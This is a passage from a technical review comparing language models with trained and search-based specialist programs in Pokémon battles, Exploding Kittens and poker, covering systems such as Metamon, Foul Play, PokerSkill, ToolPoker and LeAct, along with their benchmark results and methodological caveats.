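In poker, language models faced one strong specialist, a commercial program with private code. Trained agents and language models have also competed under the same rules in competitive Pokémon and the card game Exploding Kittens, and the trained agents did far better. They took all sixteen places in the finals of a large Pokémon contest in 2025 and won 87 to 90% of their Exploding Kittens games against two mid-sized language models. But the two sides had very different resources, and neither contest included the strongest language models of 2026.

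### Pokémon battles

Each player brings a team of six creatures and has one on the field at a time. On each turn, a player uses one of the active creature's four moves or switches to another creature. A creature that runs out of health drops out, and a player with none left loses. Both players choose at the same time, so a good player has to predict whether the opponent will attack or switch. Chance affects whether a move hits and how much damage it does.

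Players build their teams in advance, and an opponent learns a creature's moves and equipment only as they affect the battle. In the oldest versions, even the team's six species stay hidden until they appear, but since the fifth generation players have seen the opposing species before the battle starts. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 10³⁸ teams are possible in the ninth generation, counting only options that experienced players use. Poker programs track the probability of each possible hand, but there are too many Pokémon teams for a program to do the same.

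Most competitive Pokémon battles take place on Pokémon Showdown, a free website whose player ranking is called the ladder. Its most useful rating for comparing programs is GXE, the estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen player. In June 2026, the top player in Gen 9 OU, the main ninth-generation format, had a GXE of 90.1%.

### Metamon: learning from human battles

The website records battles only as a spectator would see them. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, reconstructed 475,000 battles from each player's point of view, using statistics on popular teams to fill in what the players never revealed. They trained neural networks with up to 200 million parameters on the results. Their agents, known as Metamon, do not search. On each turn they see only the opponent's active creature and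 must remember the rest.

To avoid copying people's mistakes, Metamon also learns to estimate Q(h, a), the expected result of taking action a after history h. The advantage of an action is

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Σ_b π(b | h) × Q(h, b),

where π is the agent's current policy and b runs over all its actions. In the simplest version of the training, the agent imitates a recorded action only if its advantage is positive. If attacking has a higher expected result than the agent's usual mixture of actions, it learns to attack more often. If not, it ignores the example.

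The largest agent, when trained only on human battles, had an estimated 41 to 58% chance of beating a random ladder player, depending on the generation. Adding millions of turns of recorded self-play raised this to 64 to 80% and put the agent in the top tenth of active players. The self-play used deliberately unusual teams. When Grigsby and colleagues used realistic teams instead, the agent improved against itself but not consistently against people. Replays suggested that it played as if every opponent would play the way it did, a problem similar to the private codes in Hanabi.

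Later versions also learned Gen 9 OU. The table gives GXE against people.

| Player | Gen 1 OU | Gen 9 OU |
|---|---|---|
| SyntheticRL-V2, the best public Gen 1 agent during the 2025 contest | 77% | – |
| Abra, the best public Gen 9 agent during the contest | – | 50% |
| Kadabra3, which the organisers kept private | 80% | 64% |
| Kakuna, December 2025 | 82% | 71% |
| Top-ranked person, June 2026 | – | 90.1% |

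Kakuna is strong but not superhuman. If the ratings are accurate, the top-ranked person would beat it in about four out of five Gen 9 battles.

Part of the difficulty is the variety of teams. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studied a format in which each side has two creatures on the field. Agents that trained and played with one fixed team could beat a professional. As more teams were added, the best single-team method became weaker and easier to exploit, although it coped better with teams it had not seen.

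### PokéChamp: a language model inside a search

*PokeLLMon* (2024) reported that its early language-model agent won 48.57% of 105 ladder battles, and described this as human parity. The result is weak evidence of parity because the ladder pairs players with similar ratings, which pushes everyone's win rate towards 50%. Grigsby and colleagues later ran the agent with GPT-4o in the four oldest generations, where battles are longer, and found that it was not competitive with Metamon.

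Karten, Nguyen and Jin (2025), in *PokéChamp*, built a scaffold that gives the language model a narrower job. The model suggests a few moves, predicts the opponent's likely replies and estimates the value of the positions that follow. Ordinary code supplies the damage formula and statistics on popular teams. The search then picks the move with the best worst case. When it looks one turn ahead, it chooses the move a that maximises

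min_b E[V(x′)],

where b is the opponent's choice, x′ is the resulting position and V is the language model's estimate of its value.

This formula assumes the opponent sees the move before choosing, and it never randomizes between moves. Suppose attacking wins 80% of the time if the opponent stays in and 30% if they switch, while a move that anticipates a switch wins 40% if they stay in and 90% if they switch. The search always picks the second move because its worst case is better, so an opponent who expects this can stay in and hold it to 40%. A player who chose each move half the time would win 60% whatever the opponent did.

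PokéChamp still improved considerably on its predecessor. With GPT-4o, it won 76% of battles against the best earlier language-model agent and 84% against the strongest rule-based program in the test. Running on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it won 64% against the earlier agent running on GPT-4o. Karten, Nguyen and Jin projected an Elo rating of 1300 to 1500 on the human ladder, in the top 10 to 30% of players. But Elo is a noisy measure on that ladder. In June 2026 the player ranked 13th by Elo had a GXE of only 66.7%, well below most of those ranked nearby.

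### The PokéAgent Challenge

The developers of Metamon and PokéChamp organised the PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at the 2025 machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Its battling contest used a separate server where entrants played one another and the organisers' agents. Teams could use any method. The qualifying stage lasted two weeks and included 35,000 battles in two formats, Gen 1 OU and Gen 9 OU. Each final bracket had eight places.

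No language-model agent won any of the sixteen qualifying places. Teams that had extended Metamon's public agents took thirteen, another trained agent, Porygon2AI, took one, and a search program called Foul Play took two.

PA-Agent won the Gen 1 bracket, beating another descendant of Metamon 50–28 in the final. Its developers had retrained it over six rounds, reducing the share of human battles in its data from 100% to 10%. Foul Play won the Gen 9 bracket, beating a trained agent 50–14 in the final.

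Foul Play won without learning by practice. Its developer, Patrick Mariglia, wrote a fast battle simulator and a formula for evaluating positions. The program narrows down the opponent's hidden choices from evidence such as the damage a move does, draws plausible teams that fit the evidence, and searches ten or more turns ahead on promising lines. It keeps separate statistics for each player's choices because both players choose at the same time. Specialists therefore owed their lead over language models partly to practice and partly to exact simulation. Foul Play came only eighth in the Gen 1 qualifying stage, where battles are longer and teams stay hidden.

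The time limit put language models at a disadvantage. Karten and colleagues report that these agents often switched to simpler methods when time ran short, or lost on time. The results show which systems played best at that speed, but not how much worse the language models' decisions would still have been with enough time. The organisers have since opened a ladder with almost no time limit.

Some poor play had causes other than time pressure. Karten and colleagues describe weaker models that made a small mistake and then a series of worse ones, losing battles they could still have won. Qwen models sometimes repeated damage calculations or kept checking basic facts, such as how water attacks affect fire creatures. These observations come from individual battles, so they do not show how many losses such errors caused.

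### Newer models on the untimed ladder

Karten and colleagues also rated 27 language-model configurations in Gen 9 OU, including several models from early 2026. They rated the language models only against one another, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 91% is not comparable with Kakuna's 71%, which came from battles with people.

| Model | GXE among language models | Output tokens per turn | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
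| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 54 | $0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 4,270 | $1.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 76 | $0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 137 | $0.34 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52% | 6,218 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 43% | 9 | $0.02 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42% | 4,510 | $0.21 |

Longer answers did not always mean better play. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a sentence or two per turn and did as well as GPT-5.2, which wrote about eighty times as much. This does not contradict the poker result for GPT-5.4, which came from comparing the same model with and without reasoning. Some ratings rest on very few games. Dividing each model's total cost by its cost per game gives about 130 games for each of the top two, but only 18 for Kimi K2.5 and 11 for MiniMax M2.5.

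PokéChamp's search helped small models most. It raised Gemma 3 4B's rating from 25% to 47% and the smaller Gemma 3 1B's from 13% to 42%.

Skill at Pokémon appears to be related to what standard language-model benchmarks measure, although Karten and colleagues argue that the two are nearly unrelated. Among the 16 models with scores on both, the closest benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.77 with GXE, which is substantial, and small samples of games tend to weaken such correlations. Stronger general models will therefore probably battle better too. We can't tell how close current language models are to Kakuna or Foul Play without battles between them with generous time limits.

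### Alpha-Kitten: a card game with a great deal of luck

In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents to play two-player Exploding Kittens. The draw pile contains one Exploding Kitten, and a player who draws it without a Defuse card loses. Other cards let players avoid drawing, force extra turns on the opponent, look at the next few cards or cancel an opponent's action. Neither player can see the other's hand or the order of the deck.

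The training had three stages:

1. Five learning algorithms each trained an agent for 250,000 games against a player that chose legal moves at random.
2. A larger network learned to imitate a set of six teachers. Depending on the recipe, these were the five agents and a rule-based bot, or six saved versions of one agent. One recipe skipped this stage.
3. The network played 1.25 million games in a league of fixed opponents and earlier copies of itself. It usually favoured opponents it beat about half the time, and a new copy joined every 10,000 games.

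Ananda Kumar tried five training recipes, each with two ways of updating the network, for a total of ten runs. Kumar saved many versions of the agents during training and chose the best twenty through tournaments. The champion came from a recipe that used six versions of one agent as teachers, after about 870,000 league games.

The language models were the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B. They received the same information as the trained agents, in text, and chose from the same legal moves. Each model played 4,400 games, with 200 against each of the twenty trained agents, a random player and the rule-based bot. Qwen won 10.5% of its games against the trained agents, and Gemma won 13.3%.

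### Did the language models beat random play?

The trained agents also played 1,000 games each against the random player and the rule-based bot, so the results of all four outsiders can be compared.

| Player | Wins against the 20 trained agents | Wins against the random player | Wins against the rule-based bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.3% | 66.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.5% | 50.0% | 74.0% |
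| Random player | 9.9% | – | – |
| Rule-based bot | 5.6% | – | – |

Gemma played better than random. Its win rate against the trained agents was 3.4 percentage points higher than the random player's, a difference of about six standard errors, and it won two-thirds of its games against the random player. Qwen was not detectably better than random. Its win rate against the trained agents was only 0.6 points higher, about one standard error, and it won half its games against the random player. Qwen also won 74% of its games against the rule-based bot, but this is weak evidence of skill because that bot did worse than random play against the trained agents.

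*Large Language Models as Pokémon Battle Agents* (2025) reports a small test in which a player choosing moves at random won 18% of 50 battles, while two Gemini models without extended reasoning won 62% and 71%.

The language models rarely used a tactic that Ananda Kumar calls the strongest move for controlling turns. A player who owes several turns can play an Attack card to pass them all to the opponent and add two more. Trained agents used 31.9% of their Attacks this way, compared with 3.7% for Gemma and 0.6% for Qwen, although the prompt stated the rule. The trained agents may partly have had more opportunities, because a player can do this only when already owing turns, and their figure comes from games against each other. But the random player used 5.5 to 6.8% of its Attacks this way, so Qwen, at least, seems to have missed many chances.

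The size of the trained agents' lead also depended on the opponents they trained against. One training method ensured that at least 40% of league opponents were not past copies of the network itself. Its three agents lost only 7.3% of their games against the language models, compared with 14.8% for agents trained by otherwise the same method without this rule. Each version was trained only once, so the difference could partly reflect chance. Despite their few losses to the language models, the three agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th among the trained agents.

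No frontier model took part, and the results are a poor guide to how one would do. On the Pokémon ladder, the small open models Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B were rated 43% and 37%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 91%. Luck also limits how well a better model could do. The champion won only 54.5% of its games against the other nineteen agents, so a language model as good as the champion would score slightly above half.

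### What each side had to work with

The rules were the same for both sides in these contests, but preparation and help during play differed greatly.

| Player | Practice at the game | Help during play | Time or cost of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamon agents | millions of human and self-play battles | none | standard clock |
| Foul Play | none | full simulator, team statistics, deep search | standard clock |
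| PokéChamp with GPT-4o | none | damage formula, team statistics, short search | 150 seconds per battle, plus 15 per turn |
| Language models on the untimed ladder | none | scaffold, with search for some models | $0.01 to $1.25 per game |
| Alpha-Kitten's champion | about 1.1 million games, including its teacher's | none | one pass through a small network per move |
| Qwen and Gemma in Exploding Kittens | none | rules in the prompt | slow enough to limit the number of games |

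As in poker, the language models had learned about the game only from their training text. The organisers also gave entrants with trained agents a head start by releasing Metamon's agents, over 200,000 Pokémon teams and millions of recorded battles. They released PokéChamp too, but it is a scaffold rather than an agent trained on millions of battles. They kept some stronger agents private so that entrants could not qualify just by slightly modifying the public ones.

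Exploding Kittens allows a more even comparison, because both sides saw the same information and neither had a simulator, but their preparation still differed. In 11.3% of decisions, a player had to decide whether to cancel an action without knowing which card the opponent had played. A trained agent could learn from a million games how often cancelling helped, while a language model could reason only from the rules.

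## 2025–2026: Helping a language model play, with expert rules, solvers and training

Researchers have tried to improve language models' play by adding expert advice to the prompt, by connecting the model to a solver, and by training it on a solver's choices or on self-play. Expert advice produced the clearest gain in no-limit hold'em. In spring 2026, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a large set of hand-written poker rules, and its loss to GTO Wizard AI fell from 132 to 57 mbb/hand. None of these methods made a language model as strong as the best specialist program in the full no-limit game.

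### PokerSkill: expert rules in the prompt

The scaffold by Li and colleagues is called PokerSkill. At each decision, ordinary software analyses the hand before the model sees it:

1. The software labels the situation, including the kind of shared cards on the board, the strength of the model's hand and the betting so far. It distinguishes 23 classes of hand and about 60 betting patterns.
2. It uses these labels to pick advice from a library. Before the flop, the model gets one of 12 tables of how often to fold, call or raise with each hand. Later in the hand, it gets general principles and advice for its particular situation.
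3. It estimates how much more betting the hand can stand and lists the moves it considers reasonable.
4. The model picks a move and a bet size, and the software checks that they are legal. If the check fails, which happens in fewer than 0.1% of hands, the software plays the most cautious move on the list.

The third step uses two budgets, one for attack (betting and raising) and one for defence (calling). Both follow the same formula:

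B_left = B(h, c) − Σₜ w(aₜ),

where B(h, c) is the starting budget for a hand of class h in context c, and w(aₜ) is the weight of each earlier bet. A bet of three-quarters of the pot has a weight of 1, and a bet of twice the pot has a weight of 2.

For example, a player who has paired the highest card on a safe board and holds the best possible side card normally starts with an attack budget of 3, enough to bet three-quarters of the pot on each of the three rounds after the flop. A player who has paired the second-highest card starts with 1.5 to 1.8, enough for one such bet but not two. The budgets give the model a rough plan for the whole hand without any search.

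### One hand, step by step

Li and colleagues published the record of a hand that GPT-5.5 played from the big blind with the 5 and 4 of clubs. The opponent raised to 2.75 big blinds, GPT-5.5 re-raised to 9, and the opponent called. The only reason recorded for the re-raise is "GTO range table" (GTO means game-theory optimal). The table corrects a weakness that Provost and colleagues had found in GPT-5.3, which re-raised only with its best hands.

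The flop was the 7 of spades, 6 of hearts and jack of clubs. GPT-5.5 now needed a 3 or an 8 for a straight, and the software gave it an attack budget of 5. The only move on the list was a bet of about a quarter of the pot, so the model bet 5 big blinds into a pot of 18, and the opponent called.

The next card, the 6 of clubs, also gave GPT-5.5 a chance of a flush. The model had about 4.5 of its budget left, but the only action on the list was a check, which matched the library's advice to bet less often when a new card pairs the board. Both players checked.

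The last card, the 9 of hearts, left GPT-5.5 with nothing. This time it could choose between a large bluff, a small bet and a check. It bet 21 big blinds into a pot of 28, reasoning that it would almost never win by checking and that the opponent, having checked earlier, was less likely to have a very strong hand. If the bluff always loses when called, it breaks even when the opponent folds 21/(21 + 28), or 43%, of the time.

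The rules therefore settled the first three decisions almost completely. Only on the last did GPT-5.5 have a real choice of move.

### How much the rules helped

Each version played at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI and was scored with AIVAT. Li and colleagues ran all of them except the unaided Claude Opus 4.6, whose result they took from Provost and colleagues. The table gives results in mbb/hand, with standard errors.

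| Player | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Extra High reasoning | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| No language model | – | −132 ± 19 |

Li and colleagues call these error figures standard errors in one place and 95% intervals in another. The figure they took from Provost and colleagues is a standard error, so the cautious reading is that all the figures are standard errors.

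On that reading, the gains for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are each a little over two standard errors. The gain for Claude Opus 4.7 is only 1.2 standard errors, so luck could explain it. The precision-weighted average of the three gains is about 88 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 26, so the rules very likely help language models in general.

All three models still lost. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's win rate with the rules runs from about −98 to −16 mbb/hand. The PokerSkill paper's title describes this as expert-level play, but the model had not played against people. When Li and colleagues released the code, they were still looking for strong players to test it. The runs include no GPT-6 or Claude Fable model.

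### What the rules achieved without a language model

The last row of the table comes from a program that followed the rules but always took the first move on the list. It lost 132 mbb/hand, the same as GPT-5.5 without help. After the flop in the example hand, it would have made the same moves as GPT-5.5, because the large bluff came first on the final list.

GPT-5.5 with the rules did 75 mbb/hand better than this program, a difference of 2.7 standard errors, so the model's own choices probably contributed something. The Claude models did 52 and 45 mbb/hand better than the program, but these differences are only 1.5 and 0.7 standard errors, too small to support the same conclusion. The rules may account for nearly all of the Claude models' performance.

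Even for GPT-5.5, the comparison does not measure the value of the model's judgement, because always taking the first move is a crude way to choose. A player following that rule would bluff every time in a situation like the one at the end of the example hand. A simple program that ranked the moves, or mixed them in sensible proportions, might close some of the gap without a language model.

The test also doesn't show which part of the scaffold helps a model. Li and colleagues think that language models have learned the relevant poker concepts but fail to pick the one that should decide a particular hand, which they call the "decision-binding problem". Their results fit this idea but also fit simpler explanations. The labels prevent the model from misreading its cards, the tables supply frequencies it may never have learned, and the short list removes many bad moves. Separating these effects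 would require runs with only the labels, only the tables or only the list.

### Where the poker knowledge came from

Li and colleagues describe PokerSkill as needing no training and no solver. The language model is not trained and no solver runs during play, but the rules come from experienced players among the authors who had spent years studying game theory and solver results. These experts supplied the knowledge that a specialist program would gain through self-play. PokerSkill also applies to only one game, since its tables assume two players with 200 big blinds each.

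Some of the advice is also wrong. For the last betting round, the prompt recommends that a share b/(p + b) of the range should be bluffs, where b is the bet and p is the pot before it. To make the opponent indifferent between calling and folding, the share x must satisfy

x(p + b) = (1 − x)b, so x = b/(p + 2b).

For a pot-sized bet, bluffs should therefore make up one-third of the betting hands. The formula in the prompt gives one-half because it calculates the ratio of bluffs to strong hands. Another line of the same prompt correctly gives two strong hands for every bluff.

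The rules may also make the model predictable, because when the list contains a single move, the model plays every hand of that class the same way. GTO Wizard AI would not exploit this, but an opponent who had read the published rules could.

Li and colleagues found three kinds of error in the hands that lost the most. The model sometimes picked a poor bet size, the software sometimes misclassified a borderline hand, and a series of reasonable bets sometimes left the model unable to call a raise in the last round. They attribute the third error to the lack of forward-looking search.

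### Three flaws in unaided play

Dai and colleagues developed ToolPoker, which trains a language model to consult a solver. They first studied how unaided models lose. Eight models played limit hold'em against four trained programs in matches of 100 games, with every shuffle played from both seats. All eight lost chips on average across the four opponents, from 42 for o4-mini to 206 for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model.

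From the models' written reasoning, Dai and colleagues identified three flaws:

- **Heuristic reasoning:** the models relied on rules of thumb instead of working out ranges and equilibrium play.
- **Factual misunderstanding:** they misjudged basic facts. GPT-4o called a King and a 10 of different suits a weak hand and preferred to fold, although its expected share of the pot was about 60%.
- **Knowing–doing gap:** they sometimes acted against their own conclusions. Qwen2.5-3B correctly decided to fold a 10 and a 3, then raised.

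The researchers measured these flaws by having GPT-4.1-mini rate 20 samples of each model's reasoning. The table gives the ratings for limit hold'em, from 0 to 2, where 2 means the flaw is absent.

| Model | Heuristic reasoning | Factual misunderstanding | Knowing–doing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.52 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.95 | 1.61 | 1.87 |
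| o4-mini | 1.57 | 1.65 | 1.88 |

The knowing–doing gap was the smallest problem, even for the weakest model. The larger models more often reasoned incorrectly than failed to act on their reasoning. These ratings are rough because they come from few samples and GPT-4.1-mini also rated its own reasoning.

Dai and colleagues then tried to correct the flaws through training, without giving the model a solver during play. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 examples that combined CFR+ actions with explanations written by a language model. Afterwards they applied reinforcement learning, with rewards computed from a CFR solver's regrets.

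In Leduc hold'em, the model's loss to CFR+ over 100 games fell from 68.5 to 34 chips. It wrote more like an expert, and its rating for heuristic reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.93, but it got only a little better at judging its cards, and its rating for factual accuracy rose from 0.86 to 1.06.

### ToolPoker: letting a solver choose the move

With ToolPoker, the model sends the state of the game to a solver before it acts. The solver returns a recommended action, along with figures such as the hand's chance of winning and the opponent's likely range. The model then writes an explanation and gives its final action.

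Dai and colleagues again trained Qwen2.5-7B in two stages. It first imitated examples that included calls to the solver, then learned by reinforcement with the reward

R = R_answer + α_f × R_format + α_t × R_tool.

R_answer rewards the model for choosing the solver's action, R_format for formatting its reply correctly, and R_tool for calling the solver successfully. The constants α_f and α_t weight the last two terms. The table gives chips won or lost over 100 games of limit hold'em.

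| Player | NFSP | DQN | DMC | DeepCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | −53.5 | −188 | −144 | −101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained but without a solver | −77.5 | −82.5 | −80.5 | −70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with ToolPoker | +60.5 | +63 | +61.5 | −5 |
| o4-mini, unaided | −105 | +111 | −58 | −117 |

ToolPoker finished almost level with DeepCFR, the strongest of the four programs, but 100 games are too few to show that the two are equally good.

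The language model probably adds nothing to the strength of play, because the solver supplies the move and the training rewards the model for copying it. A perfect version of ToolPoker would play exactly like its solver, and Dai and colleagues attribute its small losses to occasional failed tool calls. The experiment is evidence that a small model can learn to use a solver reliably, but it doesn't show that the model has become good at poker.

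The model adds an explanation of the solver's move. When it had the solver's figures, its reasoning received nearly perfect ratings on all three flaws. These explanations could be useful for teaching, although the solver chose the move for other reasons. A language model could also play better by departing from the solver's move to exploit a weak opponent, but ToolPoker's reward discourages this.

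### Turning a solver's mixture into a rule

*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, published in August 2026, describes a way to give a model a solver's knowledge without giving it the answer. The researchers gathered over 250 million no-limit hold'em decisions from a commercial solver, all from situations after the flop with two players left. They then trained a small decision tree to reproduce the solver's mixed strategies. Each end point of the tree stands for one action, and the probability of an action is

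π(a | x) = Σ_l ρ_l(x) × [a_l = a],

where x describes the situation and the hand, ρ_l(x) is the probability of reaching end point l, and the bracket is 1 if l stands for action a and 0 otherwise.

To produce a rule for one hand, the software finds another hand that the solver plays differently in the same situation. It then finds where their paths through the tree separate and describes the difference in words. The language models had no extra training. They received the rule in the prompt and had to estimate the probability of each action.

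In one example, a player holds a 10 and a 9 on a board of 8, 6 and 5, and faces a raise. Without help, the model mostly folds, because only a 7 would complete its straight. The solver never folds this hand. It sometimes calls and sometimes raises. The rule contrasts this hand with a Jack and a 4, which the solver folds. A 7 would complete a straight for either hand, but only the 10 and 9 would make the highest possible straight. With this rule, GPT-5.5 moved towards the solver's mix of calls and raises.

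The researchers tested eight model configurations, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. They measured the difference between the model's probability and the solver's for each action, then averaged the differences. With three possible actions, a score of 0.2 means the model put 30 percentage points of probability on the wrong actions.

| Prompt | Average distance from the solver |
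|---|---|
| Situation and hand only | 0.211 |
| With the solver's numerical summaries | 0.256 |
| With the hand's path through the tree | 0.173 |
| With the contrast rule | 0.100 |

The rules more than halved the error, while raw numbers made it worse. The models also picked the solver's most frequent action in 76% of cases, up from 57%. In Liar's Dice, a much smaller game, the rules cut the error from 0.174 to 0.105, but most of this gain came from showing the path through the tree.

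The method needs a solver for every new hand, because the software uses solver data about that hand to find its path through the tree and choose a contrasting hand. The choice of contrasting hand also gives the model a hint, because the software selects only hands that the solver plays clearly differently. If the solver always folds the contrasting hand, the model can infer that its own hand should often continue. The tree had an average error of 0.087 on a separate test set, so the language models came no closer to the solver than the small tree that supplied their rules.

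The researchers show that models can come much closer to the right mixture when someone explains the relevant difference between two hands. However, the models played no matches in this study, and the researchers say that the rules do not make a language model an independent poker player.

### Learning from self-play and from search

A model can also learn without a solver's answers. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes self-play training for Qwen2.5-3B in bargaining and in a modified form of Kuhn poker, where each game lasts five rounds and each player has a secret betting style. The model first guesses its opponent's style, then chooses an action. Training alternates between the two skills. A guess earns the reward

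r = log p(o | h, g),

where o is what the model observes next, h is the history of the game and g is the guess. The model therefore learns from how well its guess predicts the opponent's behaviour and never needs to see the true style.

In the second seat at Kuhn poker, the trained model averaged 0.091 points per game against five language-model opponents, compared with 0.031 for a version trained only to choose actions. The model's guesses about its opponent's style helped. In the first seat against one prompted opponent, it averaged 0.049 with random guesses, 0.181 with its own and 0.232 when the researchers told it the opponent's style.

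However, the trained model faced weak opponents. All the players used the same small model, and three of the comparison agents made illegal moves in 23 to 55% of their games in the first seat, with a 3-point penalty each time. The trained model still did best when the researchers excluded those games, but it did not play against CFR or any other specialist. It also learned to guess a style that stays the same for the whole game, which is a different skill from estimating the opponent's range after each bet.

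In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) turned the records of search programs into training text. The programs were similar to MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns games through self-play and search, and ran 50 simulations at each chosen position. The software then described the best move, up to one alternative and, where available, the opponent's likely reply.

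After training on these descriptions, Qwen3-4B-Base raised its win rate from 15% to 45% in games it had not trained on, and its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6. The model played board games, so these results are not evidence about play with hidden information. In poker, comparing two moves for a single hand would leave out the other hands the player could hold, which the player needs to consider to decide how often to bluff.

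### LeAct: training on a solver's strategy

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, trained a model to reproduce a solver's complete mixed strategy together with its own explanations. The model was Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. After initial training on examples from a stronger language model, it went through up to three rounds of the following steps:

1. The model sees a game state and a vague description of the solver's strategy, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls". It writes eight explanations of why that strategy is right.
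2. The software measures how much each explanation helps the model predict the solver's probabilities when it can no longer see the description.
3. The researchers keep up to two of the most helpful explanations for each state and train the model to write them, followed by the solver's exact probabilities.

The score in the second step is

Δ(z) = Σ_a π*(a | x) × [log p(a | x, z) − log p(a | x)],

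where π* is the solver's strategy in state x, and p is the model's own probability for an action with or without the explanation z. A positive score means that the explanation brings the model closer to the solver.

The table gives exploitability for single answers, so lower is better. The direct-imitation model learned the solver's probabilities without explanations.

| Game | Information sets | GPT-5.5, untrained | Direct imitation | LeAct |
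|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc with 6 ranks | 4,032 | 0.799 | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| Liar's Dice | 24,576 | – | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Leduc with 10 ranks | 47,040 | – | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Leduc with 13 ranks | 79,872 | – | 0.498 | 0.092 |

In the smallest game, a trained 8-billion-parameter model was far harder to exploit than GPT-5.5 without that training. Explanations did not help in that game, where direct imitation did even better, but they helped a lot in the biggest version of Leduc. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model can memorise the solver's strategy in a small game but not in a larger one.

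The model's performance depended partly on having seen the cards in training. When the researchers trained it on only five of the ten ranks in the middle-sized version of Leduc and tested it on the other five, its error was 0.716, compared with 0.037 after training on the full game. Two other training methods had errors of about 2.1 on the unseen ranks. Yang and colleagues describe their model's result as avoiding a catastrophic failure rather than as clean transfer.

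Their largest game was Flop Hold'em, a form of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round and has about a billion information sets. LeAct trained on roughly 80,000 of them, with a DeepCFR program as its teacher. It then played 25,000 deals from both seats, or 50,000 hands, against each of two other trained versions of the same model. It won by 60 and 62 mbb/hand, with standard errors of 13 and 28.

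LeAct never played against its teacher, so these wins do not show that it reached specialist strength. On positions outside its training data, its probabilities were very close to the teacher's, but most of those positions had an obvious best move. It could still lose many chips through a few large errors in difficult positions.

Among language models trained for large hidden-information games, DipLLM has a stronger result, because it outscored Cicero in Diplomacy without messages. The small model that Ramesh and colleagues trained for Hanabi improved greatly but stayed far below the specialists. In full no-limit hold'em, the best result from these methods is still a loss of 57 mbb/hand, by GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill.

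## 2025–2026: Language models that write the playing program

PokerSkill and ToolPoker still required a language model to respond at every decision. A model can instead write a program before the game begins, and the program then plays without the model. A correct program never misreads a card, and it can choose actions at random with exact probabilities, which language models rarely do when they play. In several small hidden-information games, a program built on a model's code beat the same model playing directly. Such programs have done much worse against established card-game engines and equilibrium solvers.

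### Code world models

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a simulator of each game, which they call a code world model, and gave it to a standard search algorithm:

1. A player that moves at random completes five sample games. The model receives the records and the written rules.
2. The model writes a Python simulator that lists the legal moves, updates the game after each move, works out what each player can see and computes the payoffs.
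3. Software turns every step of the sample games into a test. When the simulator fails one, the model sees the error message and revises the code, within a limit of 500 calls to the model.
4. The model writes a second function, which takes what one player has seen and proposes a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. Software replays that history in the simulator and checks that the player would have seen the same things.
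5. During play, the search runs 1,000 simulations before each move, starting each one from a history that the second function proposes.

If a player holds the King in a three-card poker game, the opponent might hold the Queen in one simulation and the Jack in the next. The search plays each simulation forward and pools the results wherever the player could not tell the two cases apart.

The sample games reveal the hidden cards and moves in the easier "open deck" version but never in the "closed deck" version, where software can check only that a proposed history reproduces what the player saw. For Leduc hold'em, the model needed about 4 calls with an open deck and 9 with a closed one. For Quadranto, a game the researchers invented, it needed 6 calls with an open deck and 99 with a closed one.

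Smaller models also have more trouble programming games with hidden information. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write game simulators in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*. The model improved at games with and without hidden information, but those with hidden information remained difficult.

### Results against the same model

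The program played 100 games in each seat against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves. The table averages the two seats.

| Game | Measure | Open deck | Closed deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Payoff, program and Gemini | 8.9 and 4.0 | 7.1 and 6.5 |
| Leduc hold'em | Program's winnings per game | +0.76 | +0.53 |
| Quadranto | Program's wins and losses | 83% and 13% | 70% and 24% |
| Hand of War (invented) | Program's wins and losses | 34% and 59% | 48% and 34% |
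| Gin rummy | Forfeits, program and Gemini | 0.5% and 99.5% | 57% and 43% |

Lehrach and colleagues conclude that the open-deck program beat or matched Gemini in every game except Hand of War. The gin rummy games don't measure strategy, because every one ended in a forfeit. Gemini had to name a legal move without seeing a list of them, and almost never got through a game. The program's simulator passed only about 78% of its tests. Murphy, who also worked on the original study, calls gin rummy "just too hard" in *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*, a set of slides from April 2026.

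The program's Leduc win over Gemini is unlikely to be chance, but it is little evidence of how strong the program is. The program won an average of 0.76 chips per game from Gemini and 0.98 from a player that moved at random. If about three chips change hands in a typical game, an average over 200 games has a standard error of about 0.2, so Gemini did not do detectably better than random play. In Hand of War, 50 of the open-deck program's 118 losses to Gemini were forfeits, and the program also lost about 60% of its games against the random player.

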